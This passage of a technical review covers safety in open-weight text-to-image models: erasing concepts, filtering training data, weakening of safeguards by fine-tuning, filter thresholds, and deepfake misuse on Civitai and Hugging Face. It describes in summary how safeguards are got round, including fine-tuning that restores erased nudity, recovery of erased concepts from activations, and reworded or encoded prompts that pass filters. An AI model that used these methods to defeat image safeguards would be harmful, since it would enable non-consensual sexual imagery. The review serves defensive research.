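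An older approach trains only some of the denoising steps. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to a finished picture up to a chosen step, let the model complete it several times, and reward the results. They tested this on a model of celebrity faces, where training changes the details of a face but keeps its overall structure. The method probably wouldn't help a model learn to place objects correctly, because the early steps largely decide the layout.

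Newer methods divide credit differently among the images in a group. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) turns the group's rewards into a target distribution for the model to match. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) assigns credit for covering kinds of image that the developer lists in advance. A list could suit a developer who wants a balanced range of skin tones, but the developer has to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

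### Scoring well on the trained features

A method that rewards variety needs a network to measure it, and the model can learn to raise that network's score without an equal gain on other measures of variety. DRIFT used DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look, during training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT restored 52% of the variety that plain GRPO had lost when measured by DreamSim, but 19% when measured by the Vendi score.

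The same thing happened with Perc-VC at a weight of 0.10. PickScore's encoder is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When Perc-VC used this encoder in training, the Vendi score based on CLIP features rose to 7.33, nearly three times the original model's 2.61, while the score based on DINO features was only 6% above the original model's. When Perc-VC used DINO in training, the DINO score rose to 6.88, but the CLIP score rose only to 3.94.

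Some of that extra spread may be useful variety, but some could be strange textures or stray objects. A team should therefore measure variety with at least one network that wasn't used in training, and also look at the pictures. It should be especially suspicious of a score well above the original model's.

### Repairing a finished model

*ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that collapse during reward training makes some kinds of picture rare but does not erase them from the model. If so, a short round of further training may bring them back.

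The method makes two pictures from the same prompt and starting noise. For the first, the original model runs every third denoising step and the collapsed model runs the rest. For the second, the collapsed model runs every step, but every third one without the prompt, which brings out features that now appear in its pictures whatever the prompt. The reward model ranks the two pictures, and training moves the model towards the winner and away from the loser. With a learned reward like PickScore, a further rule ensures that the first kind of picture wins at least half of the comparisons.

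They repaired two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 50 training steps each. Variety here is the average DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt. The PickScore scale is 100 times larger than the one used earlier.

| Training reward | Measure | Original model | Collapsed model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Reward | 21.73 | 23.51 | 23.26 |
| PickScore | Variety | 0.242 | 0.119 | 0.189 |
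| GenEval | Reward | 0.654 | 0.946 | 0.937 |
| GenEval | Variety | 0.339 | 0.149 | 0.231 |

Bao and colleagues report that the repaired model kept 98.9% of the reward-trained model's PickScore, but the original model already had 92% of that score before any reward training. The repair therefore kept 86% of the gain from training, and it restored 57% of the lost variety. With GenEval, it kept 97% of the gain and restored 43% of the variety. In the PickScore run, variety peaked at around step 35 and then began to fall, so a longer repair isn't necessarily better.

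### Spreading pictures apart at generation

Developers who don't want to retrain can change how the model generates. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, work on a batch of pictures from one prompt during the first fifth of the denoising process. The program takes each picture's features $h_i$ at the second of FLUX.1-dev's 57 transformer blocks and adjusts them in 30 small steps to reduce

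$\mathcal{G} = \log\,\text{mean}_{i,j}\,\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\text{sim}(h_i, h_j)}{\tau}\right)$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two pictures' features are and $\tau$ is a constant. This pushes the pictures apart, but it can also produce features that the model would never normally produce. To limit the damage, the program runs the spread-out features through the same block again and blends the result with them.

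In sets of eight pictures, the Vendi score, which measures variety, rose from 2.77 to 3.57 out of a possible 8. The CLIP score, which measures agreement with the prompt, fell from 32.43 to 32.05, and the time taken rose from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds. Generating 128 candidates and keeping eight good and varied ones did slightly better on both scores (3.61 and 32.37) but took 4.55 seconds.

The method works only when several pictures are generated at once, so it doesn't help someone who requests them one at a time. It also keeps whatever biases the model has. But it suits open weights, because users have no reason to remove a feature that gives them more choice.

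### Variety and safeguards

Tan and colleagues warn that post-training and optimisation for variety can weaken a model's built-in safeguards and reintroduce violent or pornographic content, but they report no measurements of this effect.

Fine-tuning experiments by Friedrich and colleagues support what the warning says about post-training. So does *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), which reports that LoRA fine-tuning partly reversed edits meant to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. On FLUX, 12 of the 43 images that had been safe after the edit changed category after fine-tuning, though the sample is small. No published study seems to have compared how often the same model produces unsafe images with and without a method for preserving variety.

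These methods could plausibly bring back unsafe content because several of them favour whatever has become rare. In a group of images of clothed people, for example, an image of a naked person could earn a bonus for being different. ReNFT steers the model back towards its original version, which helps preserve safeguards already in that version but could undo any added later. Scaling down a LoRA could also weaken safeguards if the LoRA contains safety training as well as reward training.

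A KL penalty or a corrected reward might instead make unsafe images less common if the reward model gives higher scores to sexualised pictures, as PickScore did in the noise experiments. Whether unsafe images become more or less common probably depends on the reward, the method and when the developer added the safeguards.

A team should measure variety and unsafe output on the same checkpoint, at the same settings. Perc-EC at 0.05 and at 0.10 produce two different models, and a safety result for one doesn't apply to the other. If the released code includes a feature that makes images differ more from one another during generation, the team should run the safety test with that feature on and with it off.

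Variety also affects how likely a user is to see an unsafe picture, even when the unsafe rate per picture stays the same. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures are unsafe. In a collapsed model, one prompt in ten might produce an unsafe picture every time and the others never, while in a varied model every prompt might produce one 10% of the time. Someone who makes ten pictures from one prompt then has a 10% chance of seeing at least one unsafe picture from the collapsed model and a 65% chance from the varied one. The team should report both the rate per picture and the share of prompts that ever produce an unsafe picture, or it may mistake restored variety for a loss of safety.

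## Making the weights themselves safer

Users of an open-weight model can leave out its filters. A safeguard inside the weights comes with every copy, and removing it means changing the weights. Friedrich and colleagues therefore consider measures taken during training more durable for open models.

A developer can filter the pretraining images, choose a safer text encoder, erase particular concepts from a finished model, or use reinforcement learning to reward safe images. All four methods have made unsafe images rarer in experiments. Later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these protections, though some hold up much better than others.

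### Filtering the training images

The PRX experiment described earlier also gives the clearest measurement of the effect of filtering. Before fine-tuning, the unsafe rate was 16.6% when the training set contained no flagged images and 26.4% when 9.6% of its images were flagged.

Most of this increase came from a small amount of unsafe material. Raising the flagged share from 0% to 1.2% added 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. A filter therefore has to be thorough. On a subset of the prompts, halving the share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 points, and removing the remaining flagged images lowered it by another 2.7.

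The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 flagged images led to an unsafe rate of 20.6% in a collection of 8 million images and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. Training for twice as long on a collection with 0.6% flagged images, which used each image twice as often, barely changed the unsafe rate.

Averaged over runs with different seeds, the unsafe rate was 17.7% for the 0% model and 21.8% for the 1.2% model, so filtering this collection completely prevented about a fifth of the unsafe pictures.

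Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones as a set (lower is better), was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. Agreement with the prompt and ImageReward scores also hardly changed. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the images, so a large loss of quality would have been surprising. A stricter filter on a stronger model could reduce quality more.

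The benefit also differed by category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images, but removing all flagged images lowered the rate of weapon pictures by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and its rate fell by 1.8 points, from 4.5% to 2.7%. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the amount of flagged training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see nudity to learn what it looks like, but that context determines whether a scene is hateful. If so, developers should filter hardest for nudity and sexual content, and rely more on other measures for hate.

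### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

It is less clear why a model trained on no flagged images produces unsafe ones at all. To check whether the filter had missed some, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that all four of their judges considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. Even that drop is uncertain, because the ordinary clean model's rate varied by more than this between seeds. When they trained on real web photographs instead of generated images, again excluding any that LlavaGuard flagged, the rate rose to 23.1%.

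This probably happens because the model combines harmless parts. People use text-to-image models because they can draw things that appear in no training picture, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. The same ability lets a model combine a person lying on the floor, a kitchen knife and a red liquid, each learned from an innocent photograph, into a picture of a stabbing. A filter that checks training images one at a time can't prevent this, and removing every image that shows a knife, a bed or a bare shoulder would ruin the model for ordinary use.

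Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination. They didn't withhold a particular combination from the training data and then test whether the model could draw it. Some of the remaining 13.6% may also be errors by the judge, which could be more common for the strange scenes that adversarial prompts describe.

Changing the text encoder helped more than using the stricter filter. SafeCLIP is a version of the CLIP encoder trained to remove unsafe concepts from its representations of text and images. The team trained PRX from scratch with each of three encoders.

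| Text encoder | Unsafe rate, filtered images | Unsafe rate, unfiltered images (1.2% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering and SafeCLIP together cut the unsafe rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. Only about 5 percentage points of this came from SafeCLIP's safety training, because ordinary CLIP was already a little safer than the default.

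The models with CLIP and SafeCLIP had nearly the same ImageReward score (−1.49 and −1.48), so the safety training doesn't seem to have reduced image quality. But both scored worse than the model with the default encoder (−1.23), so a developer who gives up a stronger encoder to use SafeCLIP may lose some quality. Developers also have to choose the encoder before pretraining, because the image model learns to work with one particular encoder. SafeCLIP can't simply replace the large vision-language model that Qwen-Image uses, for example. Friedrich and colleagues note that hardly anyone has developed safe encoders specifically for image generation.

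### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as nudity or one artist's style. It suits developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a method from 2023, is a common point of comparison. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise

$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \big[\epsilon_0(x_t) - \eta\,(\epsilon_0(x_t, c) - \epsilon_0(x_t))\big] \big\rVert^2$

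Here $c$ is the concept's name, $x_t$ is a partly denoised image, $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen model's noise estimate (with or without the prompt $c$), $\epsilon_\theta$ is the trained copy's estimate, and $\eta$ sets the erasure strength. One update goes as follows.

1. The trained copy starts to generate a picture for the prompt "nudity" and stops at a random step. The method needs no photographs.
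2. The frozen model estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, with the prompt and without it. Suppose that for one of the many values in the latent, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.2. The word "nudity" has then raised the estimate by 0.3.
3. The program reverses that effect. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$.
4. The trained copy begins with the same weights as the original, so its own estimate is 0.5. The update changes the weights slightly to bring the estimate closer to −0.1, and does the same for all the other values at once.

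After enough updates, the word pushes the picture away from nudity. Guidance strengthens this effect. At a guidance strength of 5, the original model's estimate would be $0.2 + 5 \times 0.3 = 1.7$, and the erased model's would be $0.2 - 5 \times 0.3 = -1.3$. The objective changes how the model responds to a word, but no term in it requires the model to lose what it has learned about bodies.

One version of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the picture, while another trains everything else. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly from a formula. RECE builds on UCE by repeatedly finding text representations that still produce the unwanted concept and erasing them.

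Methods that erase concepts from a model's weights vary widely in their results. In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 646 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts. The count fell to 312 and 121 with the two versions of ESD, 182 with UCE, 66 with RECE and 23 with AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts. Erasure can also damage unrelated pictures. UCE left FID on ordinary captions almost unchanged at 37.4, but EraseDiff raised it to 308, which means the pictures were severely degraded. RECE lowered the GenEval score from 42.1% to 38.4%.

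### Rewarding safe pictures

As described earlier, SafeDiffusion-R1 from Kumar and colleagues (May 2026) shifts the vector of an unsafe prompt towards safe scenes before scoring the picture. To find the direction of the shift, the program averages the vectors of a set of safe descriptions and subtracts the average for a set of unsafe ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a safety direction $v$. A prompt counts as unsafe if its vector $z_T$ points away from $v$, and a picture with the vector $z_I$ then earns the reward

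$r = z_I \cdot \dfrac{z_T + 0.5\,v}{\lVert z_T + 0.5\,v \rVert}$

If a prompt asks for a naked woman on a beach, an image of a clothed woman on a beach should now score well because it still matches the rest of the prompt. A simpler reward only penalised agreement with unsafe prompts, which gave the model no indication of what to draw instead. That reward also removed nearly all nudity, but it raised FID from 91 to 167 in the same test, while the shifted vector raised it only to 99.

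Training used about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts about counting and arranging objects. This cut the share of inappropriate pictures to 18.1% and raised the GenEval score. The share also fell for subjects missing from the unsafe training prompts, such as violence, where it dropped from 46.3% to 17.3%. The GenEval gain probably came largely from the harmless prompts, which resembled GenEval's own, since training on the nudity prompts alone raised the score by only 2 points.

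A variant that used only unsafe descriptions to define the direction produced even fewer exposed body parts than the main version, 15 compared with 31. But 33.4% of its pictures were inappropriate in some way, nearly twice the main version's share, so a developer who counted only nudity would have chosen the worse model.

On ordinary prompts, agreement with the captions hardly changed, but FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, a much larger rise than with UCE or ESD. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their synthetic training samples and the real photographs used for comparison, and don't regard it as a direct sign of worse pictures. That may be right, but FID also rises when pictures become more alike. The vectors come from HPSv2, and HPS caused the strongest shift towards White faces in the noise experiments, so developers who use this method should measure variety too.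 They should also test the wording of the safety descriptions, since one version with more varied descriptions cut the GenEval score to 10.8%.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, October 2026) instead leaves the image model frozen. Every few denoising steps, a small network estimates whether the unfinished picture is becoming unsafe. A controller then sets how strongly to suppress the unsafe part of the prompt's influence. The controller's reward rises when the picture becomes safer and falls when it intervenes strongly or moves the picture far from the original. It receives a further reward for the finished picture's safety, beauty and agreement with the prompt.

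On Stable Diffusion 3, the controller cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 44% to 23% for ordinary I2P prompts and from 52% to 19% for adversarial versions. FID rose from 14.0 to 16.3, and agreement with the prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.30. The controller was also more robust than older methods when the researchers interfered with a picture halfway through generation. But it is easy to leave out, like other remedies applied during generation, whereas SafeDiffusion-R1 changes the weights that everyone downloads.

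### Safeguards after harmless fine-tuning

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much erased content returns after harmless fine-tuning. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and a related method, SDD, then fine-tuned the models on three sets of cartoon pictures. The Pokémon and Naruto sets are popular training examples. The third, from the anime site Danbooru, was closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, though the researchers checked that it contained no overt nudity. The table shows the share of generated pictures with exposed body parts.

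| Erasure method and fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, separate LoRAs | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
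| SDD, separate LoRAs | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning on Danbooru undid most of the protection from SDD. More nudity generally returned when the fine-tuning images were closer to the erased concept, and it returned early, before the model had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first drift back towards their state before the erasure. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint could therefore miss a less safe earlier one that someone else copies.

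The rows with separate LoRAs show the team's remedy. They trained the safeguard as a LoRA, detached it during fine-tuning, trained the new style as a second LoRA, and then combined the two:

$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{style}}$

The style LoRA never trains on weights that contain the safeguard, so it cannot learn to undo the safeguard. This would work well for a company that does its own fine-tuning. It is less suitable for an open release, because users could leave out a safeguard that comes as a separate file. If the developer merges the safeguard into the weights first, users can no longer detach it before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can undo it again.

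Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned each erased model on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs and measured the change in harmfulness, $\Delta h$, on harmful prompts. The robustness score is

$R = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no change. Lower scores mean the model became less safe, and higher scores mean it became safer. The last column gives the average after fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi.

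| Erasure method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA | All weights, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| UCE | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EraseDiff | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| SPM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Scissorhands | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
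| STEREO | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| FMN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning on English captions made four of the eleven models less safe, and fine-tuning on the other languages made six less safe. Perhaps captions in a new language force the model to relearn how text relates to pictures, which many erasure methods alter. A model that generates few exposed body parts at release won't necessarily stay safe after fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn did best of the erasure methods mentioned earlier but came second to last here.

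The scores are best read as a rough ranking. They measure the change in safety, so a method that starts out much safer can rank low even if its model is still the safer one after fine-tuning. The scores also don't always fit the formula. SalUn's safety score implies that only about 0.2% of its pictures were harmful before fine-tuning. Even if fine-tuning cut that share to zero, the formula would give a robustness of only 0.55, well below the published 0.73 and 1.00.

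The two studies' results on LoRAs seem to conflict, since LoRAs did little damage to most methods in the SPQR tests but serious damage in the cartoon experiments. The reason may be how the developer added the safeguard. When Kim and colleagues erased nudity by training all the weights and then fine-tuned with a LoRA, the share of pictures classified as unsafe hardly changed (9.2% before, 8.9% after). When the safeguard was itself a LoRA, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. Alam and colleagues also found that LoRAs of higher rank did more damage.

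Newer models have the same weakness. On FLUX, ESD scored 0.68 after fine-tuning on English captions and 0.32 after fine-tuning on captions in the other languages, while UCE scored 0.91 and 0.63. The loss is easy to overlook because the usual measures of image quality mostly improved during fine-tuning. Repeating the original erasure partly reversed the loss, restoring 86% of the initial safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN.

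In the PRX experiment, fine-tuning reduced the advantage of filtered over unfiltered training images from 4 points to 1.3. SafeCLIP's advantage over the default encoder shrank much less, from 6.6 points to 5.9, presumably because fine-tuning didn't change the encoder. No comparable test seems to exist for safety-directed reinforcement learning, or for the targeted training that reduced failures by 77–98% in FLUX.2. Developers can run such a test by fine-tuning the release candidate on a few harmless datasets, including one with captions in another language, and repeating the safety test.

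### Looking inside erased models

Researchers have also examined whether a model can still draw an erased concept under other conditions. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) audits six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using thirteen concepts that include objects, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and nudity.

The audit uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Shi and colleagues compared the original and erased models on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, to find features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then added a fixed signal for those features, taken from the original model, to the erased model's activations as it generated new scenes, without changing the prompts or weights. They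 counted a concept as recovered if it appeared significantly more often than with a random signal, and by at least 20 percentage points.

In about a fifth of the candidate cases, the erased model still drew the concept without any intervention. Of the 78 pairs of method and concept, 67 had enough suitable cases for the full audit, and 40 of those met the recovery criterion. For objects and nudity, 26 of 28 pairs met it, compared with 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. Nudity returned in 48–77% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for the random signal.

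These numbers are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, and the total of 40 combines two ways of choosing where to intervene, which separately recovered 22 and 37 pairs. For cats erased with UCE, the original test succeeded 76% of the time. In a new test with settings fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random signal. Some of the detector's successes were only patches of fur. A small test on FLUX showed almost no difference, with 11 successes out of 48 for the signal and 8 for the random one.

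A recovery is also hard to interpret, because the added signal carries information about the concept from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The erased model may have retained information about cats, or only the ability to draw whatever the signal describes. The audit can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't measure how much information about a concept remains in an erased model. It does show that a model can stop drawing something on request and still be able to draw it. Developers should therefore describe an erased concept in the model card as suppressed, not as absent from the model.

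## Filters and platform moderation for open weights

Image models with safeguards built into their weights still produce some unsafe images, so many services also filter the model's inputs and outputs. These filters work best when the model runs on a company's own servers. Once people can download the model, moderation depends largely on the sites where they share models and images.

### Where each filter sits and what it misses

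A prompt filter checks the user's prompt before the image model runs. The simplest filters look for words on a list. Others use a classifier that sorts prompts by meaning, or a language model that applies a written policy. Refusing a request at this point takes very little compute because the service hasn't generated anything yet.

An image filter runs after the autoencoder has turned the latent into a picture and before the user sees it. The filter can therefore check the actual result, but the service uses compute on pictures it may throw away. A service that edits photographs can also run the filter on the photographs users upload.

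A prompt filter can't determine from the text what the model will draw. Someone who has added a LoRA trained on pictures of a real woman may need only a meaningless trigger word to generate images of her. An image filter can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether the person shown agreed to it or even exists.

Zhang and colleagues tried several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on their benchmark of risky prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture.

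| Filter | All 14 categories | Explicit pornography | Bloody scenes | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| Keyword list (prompt) | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Text classifier (prompt) | 17.0% | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% |
| LAION's NSFW detector (image) | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Q16 (image) | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% |

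The prompt filters did far better, but the test favours them. The researchers had reworded the prompts to make the risky content clear, and they wrote the keyword list for these categories because existing lists missed too much. The figures also cover only risky prompts, so a list that blocked every mention of "blood", including harmless ones like blood oranges, would not score any worse.

With all four filters combined, 8.9% of prompts still got through. If the filters had failed independently, only about 1.4% would have. They tend to miss the same prompts, so adding another filter like them may help little.

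Deliberate attacks also weaken each filter in a different way. One method replaces risky words with invented strings that the image model's text encoder encodes in much the same way. These strings get past a keyword list, but the text classifier still catches many of the altered prompts. Attacks that use a language model to describe the scene in metaphors work better against the classifier.

### Older and newer image filters

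The safety checker released with the original Stable Diffusion in 2022 was designed to detect only sexual content, not violence such as a beheading. Vision-language classifiers such as LlavaGuard are more flexible because developers can add a category by rewriting the classifier's policy.

The error rates of the older checker and newer vision-language models are hard to compare because few tests run both on the same labelled pictures. LAION's detector is a reasonable stand-in for the older checker, since both classify a picture from its CLIP vector. As described earlier, LAION's detector caught 98% of pornographic pictures but only 2% of bloody ones, while a small vision-language model caught 71% of risky pictures across all categories. The newer kind therefore covers a much wider range of unsafe content, but a specialised older filter can still detect nudity very well.

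A newer filter isn't always stricter. In the PRX experiment, Stable Diffusion's older checker flagged as many images from the cleanest model as Llama Guard 3 did.

Filters also differ in what they classify as unsafe. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, compared the ratings that the model-sharing site Civitai gave to users' example images with the results of OpenAI's moderation tool. The two conflicted for 23% of the requests containing those images. Counting Civitai's "R" rating, which includes partial nudity, as safe reduced this to 16%.

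*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites an audit which found that NSFW classifiers mistake pictures of women for explicit content more often than they do pictures of men. A service that measures only its overall rate of wrong blocks could miss this difference.

### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers return a score, and the service chooses the score at which it blocks a picture. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests leads to an unsafe picture, and the filter catches 95% of unsafe pictures while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million pictures, 1,000 are unsafe and the filter blocks 950 of them. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. The share of blocked pictures that are really unsafe is

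$\dfrac{950}{950 + 9990} \approx 0.087$

or about 9%. The filter is quite accurate, yet about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes, because safe pictures are so much more common.

Moving the threshold changes the balance. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column assumes a person spends 30 seconds on each blocked picture.

| Unsafe pictures caught | Safe pictures wrongly blocked | Blocked per million | Share of blocks that are correct | Unsafe pictures missed | Hours of review |
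|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 50,940 | 2% | 10 | 425 |
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 9% | 50 | 91 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1,799 | 44% | 200 | 15 |

At the stricter settings, having people review every block is therefore a poor use of their time, and they may start to assume that every flag is a false alarm. A wrong block usually means only that a user loses one picture and has to try again, so the service can let most blocks stand without review. A person should review the case before the service does something more serious, such as closing an account.

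Reviewing blocked pictures also doesn't find the unsafe ones that the filter missed. At the middle setting, about 1 in 20,000 of the pictures that pass is unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would probably contain none. User reports and samples weighted towards pictures that scored just below the threshold are better ways to find unsafe pictures.

A service can set a different filter threshold for each category of content. It makes sense to accept many wrongly blocked images to catch one more sexual image of a child, but not to catch one more cartoon fight.

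### Why filters protect hosted services better

On a hosted service, users can't switch the filter off. The company can also see someone trying fifty versions of a blocked prompt, suspend the account, and update the filter for everyone that evening.

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out. Even someone who couldn't edit the code could test pictures against their own copy of the filter until one passed, and nobody would notice.

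Whoever runs the model has to install a filter, because hosting alone doesn't protect anyone. Developers of open models try to ensure that a filter is installed through their licences.

### What licence terms can achieve

Black Forest Labs releases its most capable open models under licences that require filters whenever the model runs, and supplies filters with the weights. The company also sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. It reports that ordinary moderation nearly eliminated FLUX.2's remaining failures in further tests by Cinder, but doesn't give figures.

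Like Krea's licence, such terms are useful mainly against businesses that the developer can identify. If the terms require a filter without saying how well it must work, even these businesses could comply by using one that misses most violence.

The requirement to use filters doesn't cover the smallest FLUX.2 models, with 4 billion parameters, because Black Forest Labs released them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Protection for these models therefore depends on the weights. The company expects its smaller models to be the most widely used on personal computers, and reports that they failed least often in Cinder's tests.

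### Models of real people on Civitai

Three studies measured misuse on Civitai before the site changed its rules in May 2025. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with a total of 14.9 million downloads. About 80% were LoRAs. The people depicted were not all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

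The same team then labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using their names and descriptions. They left out models with few downloads to concentrate on those that people used. They identified about 2,080 models of real people (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), 96% of which depicted women. The researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they couldn't say how many models people used for sexual images. Only 0.1% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nsfw", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and uploaders had a reason to be discreet.

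Descriptions and tutorials suggested that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could be enough to make such a model.

Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar count using a different method. Their data covered 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, and the site had marked 33,804 LoRAs and other add-ons as depicting a real person. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they counted 16,078 different people.

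They also report that the share of NSFW images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They counted everything above the site's mildest rating as NSFW, including revealing clothes and light violence, so the 80% is not a measure of pornography alone.

Ghosh and colleagues studied bounties on Civitai, which are rewards that users offered for a model or picture they wanted. They collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and classed 43% as NSFW, using a stricter definition that began at partial nudity. A language model picked out possible requests for real people, and a person checked each one and confirmed 323. That is probably an undercount, because the language model refused to process the most explicit images and judged those requests from their text alone.

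Civitai's old rules help explain the numbers. As Hawkins and colleagues describe, the site banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by showing a clothed sample picture. The site was stricter about child abuse material, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for it.

### The 2026 investigation of Hugging Face

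In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published an investigation of Hugging Face's Spaces, small web apps that let people run a model in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

The team collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June, up to 100 for each. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. It found checks on the output in 3% of them and no checks on the prompt or uploaded image. Most of the output checks were the old Stable Diffusion one. A code review can't detect safeguards in a model's weights, so the team also tested the models themselves.

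*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. Testers gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied. According to the article, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this.

The team ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message without generating anything. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified them, and people spot-checked the results.

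- 73% of the requests, or about 790, were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual, but repeated attempts may have inflated it. Every request failed, so someone who wanted a nude picture may have reworded the prompt and tried again, and each version would have counted. To protect privacy, the team recorded no accounts or addresses, so the number of people who sent the requests is unknown. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

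Even so, the results affect where a filter's threshold should be set. If 61% of requests are attempts to sexualise someone (83% of 73%), and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, more than 99% of its blocks will be correct. Human review of those blocks would be almost unnecessary. But the filter would still miss about 30 in every 1,000 requests, so a service like this needs a much better filter than an ordinary service does, or a model that can't fulfil these requests.

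### What the platforms changed

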